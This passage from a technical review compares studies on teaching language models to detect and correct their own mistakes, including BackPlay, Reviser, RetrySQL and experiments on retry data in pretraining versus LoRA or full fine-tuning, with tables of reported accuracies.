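*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison in a slightly different system. It leaves a finished diffusion model unchanged and trains a small separate network to detect that model's errors. The detector uses the model's internal state to estimate, for each visible token, the probability that it matches the original text. At regular intervals during generation, the system blanks out a few of the tokens most likely to be wrong, and the original model fills them in again.

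To create training examples, the program takes a partly blanked text and blanks out more of it. The model guesses the newly hidden tokens with little context. The program then returns to the fuller version and inserts the guesses in which the model was most confident. A guess that looked reasonable earlier may now clash with the words around it, as "Italy" does in the earlier example once "Paris" appears.

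For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a second detector on random tokens, with everything else unchanged. They also tested a version that had no detector and blanked out tokens at random. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Tokens filled per run | No correction | Random blanking | Detector trained on random errors | Detector trained on own errors |
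|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 74.3% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 51.1% | 49.4% | 59.5% |

At five tokens per run, training the detector on the model's own errors raised accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than 2 points for training it on random errors. The detector trained on random errors did worse than blanking tokens at random.

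The number of runs suggests why. When the model fills in one token per run, each token the system blanks out adds about one run. The model averaged 160 runs per problem without correction and 158 with the detector trained on random errors, so that detector can hardly have flagged anything. With the detector trained on the model's own errors, the average was 246, roughly 86 more than without correction. The first detector had learned to recognise random errors like "umbrella", which the model almost never makes.

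The random-error detector might have done better with a lower threshold for flagging a token. Liu and colleagues used the same threshold for this detector and the one trained on the model's own errors. Besides being less plausible, an inserted random token is nearly always wrong, whereas many of the model's own guesses are right, so the two detectors' scores may be on very different scales. The random-error detector was more useful on MBPP, a set of programming problems. At four tokens per run, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 29.8% with that detector and to 33.8% with the one trained on the model's own errors.

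The better detector flagged many correct tokens, or at least many that the model could not improve. At one token per run, it blanked out about one token for every two in the answer, and accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. But random blanking needed more runs at every speed and was less accurate, so the detector must have been better than chance at picking tokens.

*RIV* (2025), which describes a diffusion model for images and text, had already warned that when a program generates the errors, simple ones may crowd out the more valuable logical ones. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with that warning.

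### A left-to-right model with a delete key

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) adds editing to an ordinary left-to-right design. At each step, the model can insert a token, move a cursor, delete the token before the cursor, or stop, and a simple program carries out the action. The model's input is the list of its past actions rather than the finished text, so a deleted token remains in the input, much as a cancelled attempt does before BACK.

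Diab took models with 100 million and 300 million parameters that could already insert and move, and trained them further on text with deliberate mistakes. For 5% of the tokens, the program types a wrong token taken from within four positions in the same text, immediately deletes it, and types the right one. The loss excludes the wrong token. This is retry data for single words, with a real deletion instead of a marker.

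The models then continued 3,000 passages of web text. They made 26 to 33 deletions per 1,000 new tokens, compared with 46 per 1,000 in the training data. Almost every deletion removed the token the model had just written. Models without this error training never deleted anything.

Most of the deleted tokens were unlikely. Diab scored the text with GPT-2, which gave the deleted tokens a median probability of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens the models kept. The replacement was more likely than the deleted token in 68% to 71% of deletions, and in 6% the model typed the same token again.

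These figures are less impressive than they sound, because if the first token was very unlikely, almost any other choice will tend to be likelier. Diab therefore calls the deletions "a local clean-up rather than evidence of better text". Although the models were best at deleting repeated words, the deletions didn't make the text less repetitive, and the share of repeated four-token sequences rose by 0.6 points at the smaller model size.

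A deletion rate of about 3% is also not much higher than the false-alarm rate. On human text without a planted mistake, the smaller model deleted the last token with a probability of 2% to 4%, depending on the order in which the text had been written. It seems to delete surprising words whether or not they are wrong.

The mistakes that Diab's models catch come from choosing each token at random according to its probability, which sometimes produces a token to which the model assigned a very low probability. Rereading the text is enough to detect such a token, but it would not reveal a wrong sum to which the model assigns a high probability.

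### Why realistic mistakes taught so little

Diab also trained versions of the smaller model on different kinds of wrong token, then inserted mistakes into new text to see which the models would delete. The table gives the probability that the next action was a deletion.

| Wrong tokens in training | After a random token | After a repeated token | On clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nearby text | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
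| Drawn by word frequency | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Likely next tokens according to GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each version of the model mainly learned to delete the kind of mistake in its training data. When the mistakes were words taken from nearby text, the model learned to spot repetition, because those words had often just appeared. GPT-2's suggestions were the most realistic mistakes, but the model learned almost nothing from them.

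The weight formula for corrupted contexts, which gives the probability that a token is genuine, explains this. If the planted mistakes follow the same distribution as genuine text, that probability is the same for every token, here 95%. The model then can't tell mistakes from correct words and can do no better than delete 5% of the tokens at random. On clean text, the version trained on GPT-2's suggestions did delete with a probability of 5%. Many of those suggestions also weren't mistakes. In a related test, GPT-2 gave 46% of its own suggestions a higher probability than the original word.

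GPT-2 is a separate model, so this did not directly test the model's own errors. But the same argument applies to any mistake a model samples from a good estimate of what comes next. A realistic error is useful for training only if the model also has some evidence that the token is wrong, and it often has none right after writing the token.

Later text could supply that evidence, as it does in diffusion models. Diab tried leaving each mistake in place for one or three more tokens before deleting it, and the text got worse. The test of planted mistakes covered only the next action, so it could not show whether these models caught more plausible errors later.

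### Corrupting a model's internal state

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) injected errors into a model's working memory instead of its text. Their task resembles iGSM, but the problems are lists of formulas in arithmetic modulo 23 instead of English text. One formula might define $x_{23}$ as $x_7 + x_{42}$, and the model has to find the value of every variable.

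The model runs the same few layers over the whole problem repeatedly instead of writing out its steps. Each run should determine the values one step further along the chain of formulas, so longer problems need more runs. Between runs, the model converts its internal state for each variable into a definite number, and the next run starts from those numbers. During training, a program occasionally changes some of these numbers at random. After the next run, the loss still penalizes any error in the values that should be known by then.

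Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on up to 128, counting a problem as solved only if every value was right. Models trained to write a chain of thought solved almost all problems of the training size and managed ones of about 40 variables, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond that. The recurrent model did much better even without injected errors, and with them it was nearly perfect at every size tested.

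That improvement depended on the model's size. When the repeated part had two layers, the injected errors made no significant difference, but with four layers they brought accuracy close to perfect. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers because it has to find and repair old errors before it can carry out the current step.

Injected errors were not essential for generalising to longer problems. For a separate analysis, Altabaa and colleagues picked the best of several two-layer models trained without injected errors, and it solved 99.98% of the out-of-distribution test. The errors may mainly make such a result more reliable. The researchers do not report how often the finished model made and then corrected its own mistakes.

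This design makes repair unusually easy because the formulas remain in view and the model can recalculate every value on each run. A randomly changed number disappears as soon as the model redoes the calculation, and so does a real error caused by a wrong input, once the input is right. But if the model consistently gets a particular sum wrong, it will probably repeat the error on the next run.

### When a model's own errors are better practice

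BackPlay shows that self-generated errors can be far better than random ones for training an error detector in a diffusion model that fills several tokens at once. Their 10-point advantage at five tokens per run is much too large to be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Such a model makes many of its errors by choosing tokens without seeing their neighbours, and the mismatch becomes visible once the neighbours are filled in. Random tokens give a detector little practice in noticing such mismatches.

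This leaves the question open for retry data. A left-to-right model has already read everything before the token it is writing, so its mistakes are less often due to missing context. It also has to produce the correction itself. If its calculation was wrong, training on its own errors may teach it to doubt an answer without enabling it to find a better one. Program-generated errors can also be good enough when they match the model's typical mistake, as they did in the school maths experiments.

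BackPlay is most like an ordinary language model at its slowest setting, where it fills in one token per run and each new token can depend on all those already in place. At that setting, self-generated errors beat random ones by only one point on GSM8K and 0.2 points on MBPP, and either difference could be due to chance.

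## Whether the errors must be present from pretraining

Ye and colleagues found that a model pretrained on clean solutions reached about the same accuracy as one pretrained on errors, provided that its later training on retry data was long and could change all of its parameters. Fine-tuning fell short when most of the parameters stayed frozen. The researchers "strongly discourage" fine-tuning as a way to teach a model to correct errors and advise developers to put retry data into pretraining, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion than that.

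Pretraining comes before fine-tuning, uses more text and often updates more parameters. Most comparisons change more than one of these factors at once, so if fine-tuning on errors fails to teach self-correction, that alone does not show that the errors came too late.

### Low-rank fine-tuning on school maths

LoRA, the method Ye and colleagues tested most, leaves a model's original matrices alone and adds a small correction to some of them:

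$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is a frozen $d \times d$ matrix. $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, so training adjusts $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. With $d = 768$, as in their model, and rank $r = 4$, that is 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

They started from models pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with an injection rate of 0.2 per step. They used as many tokens as in pretraining for the medium problems, and half as many for the hard ones. They report that training had levelled off by then, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the results. The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets.

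| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining only | 91.8% | – |
| Then LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then LoRA, rank 16 | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| Then LoRA, rank 64 | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Then LoRA, rank 128 | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Then LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Then full fine-tuning | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2% | 96.3% |

LoRA raised accuracy by about one point at best, and at low ranks it lowered accuracy. The averages include many easy problems, so they understate the drop on long ones. On medium problems with 23 operations and the question after the problem statement, rank-4 LoRA without masking cut accuracy from 78% to 63%.

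Loss masking made no difference when all parameters could change, but it added five points at rank 4 and about one point at rank 256. Ye and colleagues do not explain this, but one possibility is that unmasked retry data trains the model to write wrong quantities as well as right ones. A small update may be able to make wrong quantities more likely in general, but not to capture the finer distinctions that keep each wrong quantity less likely than a right one.

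Their conjecture addresses a different question, why LoRA fails to teach correction at all. They suggest that after a mistake, the model has to revise its internal calculation to find another step, which may require larger changes than LoRA allows. They argue that if finding another step were easy, regenerating it a few times would have helped more. But regeneration helped much more with a perfect detector, which weakens this argument.

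Ye and colleagues describe rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning, but this is true only of the matrices they adapted: the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the query and value matrices, which help determine what the model takes from earlier text. The query and value matrices hold $2d^2$ of the roughly $12d^2$ parameters in a standard GPT-2 layer, so about five sixths of each layer stayed frozen at every rank. The problem may have been which parameters could change as well as how many.

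LoRA also did better on one kind of test than the overall averages suggest. When the program took a finished problem and asked for a different quantity, models pretrained on clean data averaged 91.0% and those pretrained on retry data averaged 94.5%. LoRA at rank 128 without masking reached about 93.5%, nearly three quarters of that gain. Ye and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned models retried, so corrections may not explain the improvement. Still, their conclusion that a model cannot learn the skill through LoRA seems too strong.

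### Training all the parameters later

Full fine-tuning trained the clean models on as many tokens of retry data as they had seen of clean text in pretraining. They did slightly better than the models pretrained on retry data, but had trained on twice as many tokens in total. Ye and colleagues therefore also pretrained models on retry data for twice as long, and the fully fine-tuned models did no better than these.

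Neither comparison suggests that starting late hurts accuracy much. With the same amount of retry data, the models that started late did at least as well as those that started earlier, helped by their additional clean text. With the same total amount of text, they had no advantage, but their accuracy was already 96.9%, so an earlier start could have added at most about three points.

Full fine-tuning did better than pretraining on retry data on some of the longest problems and worse on others. On medium problems with 23 operations, it reached 88.3%, while pretraining on retry data reached 91.6% with half the total text. On hard problems with 32 operations and the same question order, full fine-tuning reached 95.6% and pretraining reached 91.7%. Ye and colleagues did not include a model trained for twice as long on clean text, so some of the gain from full fine-tuning could come from extra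 practice at maths.

The fine-tuning was also very heavy. The medium models read about 39 billion tokens of retry data, and the highest learning rate was half that of pretraining, so training could still change the model a great deal. Ye and colleagues call it "essentially continued pretraining" and point out that it takes no less compute than pretraining on retry data. They did not test whether less fine-tuning would have been enough.

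### Retry data for database queries

*RetrySQL* suggests that much less retry data may be enough. Researchers at the Polish company Allegro trained a model to turn questions about a database into queries in SQL, the standard database language. They started with OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on code, including SQL. GPT-4o wrote out the steps behind 9,135 correct queries. A program then added errors by inserting later steps too early, each followed by BACK and the right step.

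A linear probe on a model that had not trained on retry data distinguished these misplaced steps from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 82%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of step, so guessing would give 50%. As in the maths experiments, some error detection was present before any training on errors. But the only errors in the test were injected steps that were out of order, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model notices its own mistakes.

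The next table shows how well the models' queries retrieved the right data on 1,534 test questions. The injection rate is the chance of an error at each step.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond OpenCoder's own | 30.0% |
| All parameters, no errors | 54.7% |
| All parameters, rate 0.1 | 56.5% |
| All parameters, rate 0.2 | 58.7% |
| All parameters, rate 0.3 | 58.7% |
| All parameters, rate 0.5 | 57.6% |
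| LoRA rank 8, rate 0.3 | 11.7% |
| LoRA rank 64, rate 0.3 | 50.1% |
| LoRA rank 256, rate 0.3 | 49.9% |

*RetrySQL* trained all parameters for five passes over 9,135 examples, which it calls "continued pre-training" but most researchers would call fine-tuning. At the stated batch size, this is about 360 updates, compared with at least 100,000 in the maths experiments. The four-point gain therefore came from a small amount of retry data added after pretraining.

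The gain is somewhat uncertain. It amounts to about 60 questions, and the reported variation covers only repeated answers from the same trained model, not repeated training runs. Retry data beat error-free data in 18 of the 20 versions tested, which differed in their injection rates and in how the program chose the errors. But all 20 were compared with the same error-free model, so if that model had an unlucky training run, they could all look better than they are.

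The LoRA results are harder to interpret. *RetrySQL* concludes that LoRA cannot teach a model to learn from retry data, but it has no LoRA run on error-free steps for comparison, so LoRA might have scored just as badly without injected errors. At rank 8, the model did much worse than OpenCoder with no further training, so it had apparently failed to learn the task or the format. The LoRA runs used the same learning rate and number of passes as full training, and 360 updates may have been too few.

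*RetrySQL* considers whether retry data taught the fully trained models to correct themselves or only acted as augmentation, meaning extra variety in the training text. As evidence against augmentation alone, it reports that the model was less confident about the tokens just before BACK than about those just after. However, any model that imitates retry data well would show this pattern, because the program chooses the misplaced step at random, which makes it much harder to predict than the right step that follows. A count of how many real mistakes the model repaired would be better evidence, but the paper does not give one.

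### Fine-tuning the protein model

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the ability to reflect comes only from pretraining. They fine-tuned a protein model on data with random errors in 60% of the sequences, and it never used the correction marker on the test spectra. Whole-peptide precision rose by less than one point in eight of the nine species. In the ninth, rice bean, the reported precision fell by about nine points, but probably only because of the misprint in the clean model's score.

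Fine-tuning raised average precision on single amino acids from 71.4% to 72.9%, although precision fell for yeast and honeybee. Pretraining with the same kind and rate of errors raised the average to 76.6%.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the fine-tuning lasted or which parameters it changed. Their explanation for the failure concerns a different kind of model, such as ProLlama, which was pretrained on natural language and then fine-tuned on proteins. They argue that such a model cannot transfer its reasoning from language to proteins, but their own fine-tuned model was apparently a protein model from the start, with no English reasoning to transfer.

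The protein models pretrained with errors rarely corrected anything, and much of their gain probably came from less memorisation. If so, timing could still matter, because the errors have to be present while the model makes its many passes through the data. Fine-tuning begins after the model has memorised the data, and a short run may not undo that.

### Which comparisons isolate timing

The comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

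| Comparison | When errors begin | Amount of retry data | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maths: LoRA or full fine-tuning | Same | Same | Different |
| Maths: full fine-tuning or pretraining | Different | Same | Same |
| Maths: full fine-tuning or pretraining for twice as long | Different | Half as much in fine-tuning | Same |
| SQL: LoRA or all parameters | Same | Same | Different |
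| Proteins: fine-tuning or pretraining | Different | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the maths experiments test timing reasonably well, and timing had little effect in them. They also give the best evidence that it matters which parameters are trained, because LoRA and full fine-tuning on the medium problems started from the same kind of model and used the same amount of retry data. On the hard problems, LoRA had only half as much retry data as full fine-tuning. It remains unclear how much retry data fine-tuning needs, because the maths and SQL experiments each used only one amount.

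### Recovery from errors after ordinary pretraining

Models can also learn to recover from mistakes without injected errors in their training text. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of the open OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from the first stage of pretraining, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

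Researchers at Essential AI planted errors in worked solutions and let the models continue. For maths problems, a language model turned a correct solution into a short computer program, changed the program, and turned it back into text. The change might be a different starting number or operation, or an added or omitted step. The researchers kept only the versions that led to a wrong answer. They then gave each checkpoint the problem, the faulty solution and the word "Wait", and tested whether it reached the right answer. Other tests covered code, logic and general knowledge.

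They estimated the computation used in pretraining as

$$C = 6nt$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters and $t$ the number of training tokens. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of $C$, with an average correlation of 0.76 over the six tests and 0.84 on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up set of school maths problems. Signs of reflection appeared early. After 38 billion tokens, about 1% of the tokens in its last tested checkpoint, the smallest model followed "Wait" by objecting that 42.6 was not a whole number.

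At least one recovery occurred in 231 of the 240 checkpoint-test pairs, which is a low bar because each test had between 605 and 9,070 problems. Shah and colleagues also count every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions a mistake. A model with more pretraining is generally better at solving the original problem, so part of the trend may come from solving it again rather than from finding the error.

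They examined the role of "Wait" by comparing it with no prompt and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The results roughly followed

$$a_{\text{Wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

where $e$ is the share of continuations that explicitly point out an error, $a_{\text{told}}$ is accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy without a prompt, counting only right answers that mention no error. When a model pointed out an error after "Wait", it did about as well as when the prompt had told it there was one. Further pretraining made it do so more often.

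This task is easier than self-correction because the prompt hints at a mistake and the errors are planted. Shah and colleagues therefore ran a second version using the models' own wrong solutions, again followed by "Wait". The correlations below are averages over the six tests.

| | Planted errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with at least one recovery | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 |
| Correlation of accuracy with log compute | 0.76 | 0.36 |
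| Correlation of explicit reflection with log compute | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With more pretraining, the models pointed out their own errors more often, and this improvement was almost as consistent as it was for planted errors. Their success at fixing their own errors improved much less consistently. The test on their own errors was especially hard, because it used only questions that every checkpoint of the same model size had answered wrongly, in some cases as few as 41. Even so, the result fits the fine-tuning experiments, where models flagged many mistakes that they could not fix.

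The faulty reasoning also continued to influence the models. On GSM8K-Platinum, they generally gave a higher probability to the wrong answer it led to than to the right one. This tendency weakened during pretraining and nearly disappeared in some checkpoints of the largest model.

Shah and colleagues were surprised to see so much explicit reflection in models trained on web text. They did not search that text for corrections, and it may have contained natural equivalents of retry data. If so, corrections in pretraining could still be important, but developers might not need to inject them.

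### Fine-tuning models that may already have the skill

The maths models started fine-tuning with no experience of corrections, whereas a large model pretrained on ordinary text may already have some ability to recover from errors. Fine-tuning might then only need to make it use that ability more often. Tsui favours this explanation for the smaller blind spot after his fine-tuning on reasoning traces. He also tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 600,000 traces, and their blind spot was on average 84% smaller than that of the models they came from. His own fine-tuning shrank the blind spot by 76% with less than a hundredth as many traces. The training data differed, but the results suggest that a modest amount can be enough, at least for the inserted errors he tested.

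Upadhyaya and Sridharamurthy (2024), in *Internalized Self-Correction for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions in which about 15% of the sentences were wrong, each followed by a reason and a correction. They then made the model continue from the statement that an hour has 50 minutes. It flagged the mistake and correctly converted three hours to 10,800 seconds, while a version trained without errors answered 9,000. This is a single example with an error the researchers supplied, and they give no success rates.

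Other attempts at fine-tuning were less successful, but timing is not the only possible reason. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, fine-tuning with LoRA produced more attempts at correction but no higher success rate. That fits Ye and colleagues' conjecture about LoRA, but the study did not fine-tune all parameters for comparison. Qiu and Agarwal trained their students for only 48 updates, and the students became better at predicting corrections but not at recovering. Wu and colleagues' models corrected injected errors well after fine-tuning and failed mainly on real ones. None of these studies gave another model the same errors during pretraining, so they cannot show that introducing the errors earlier would have helped.
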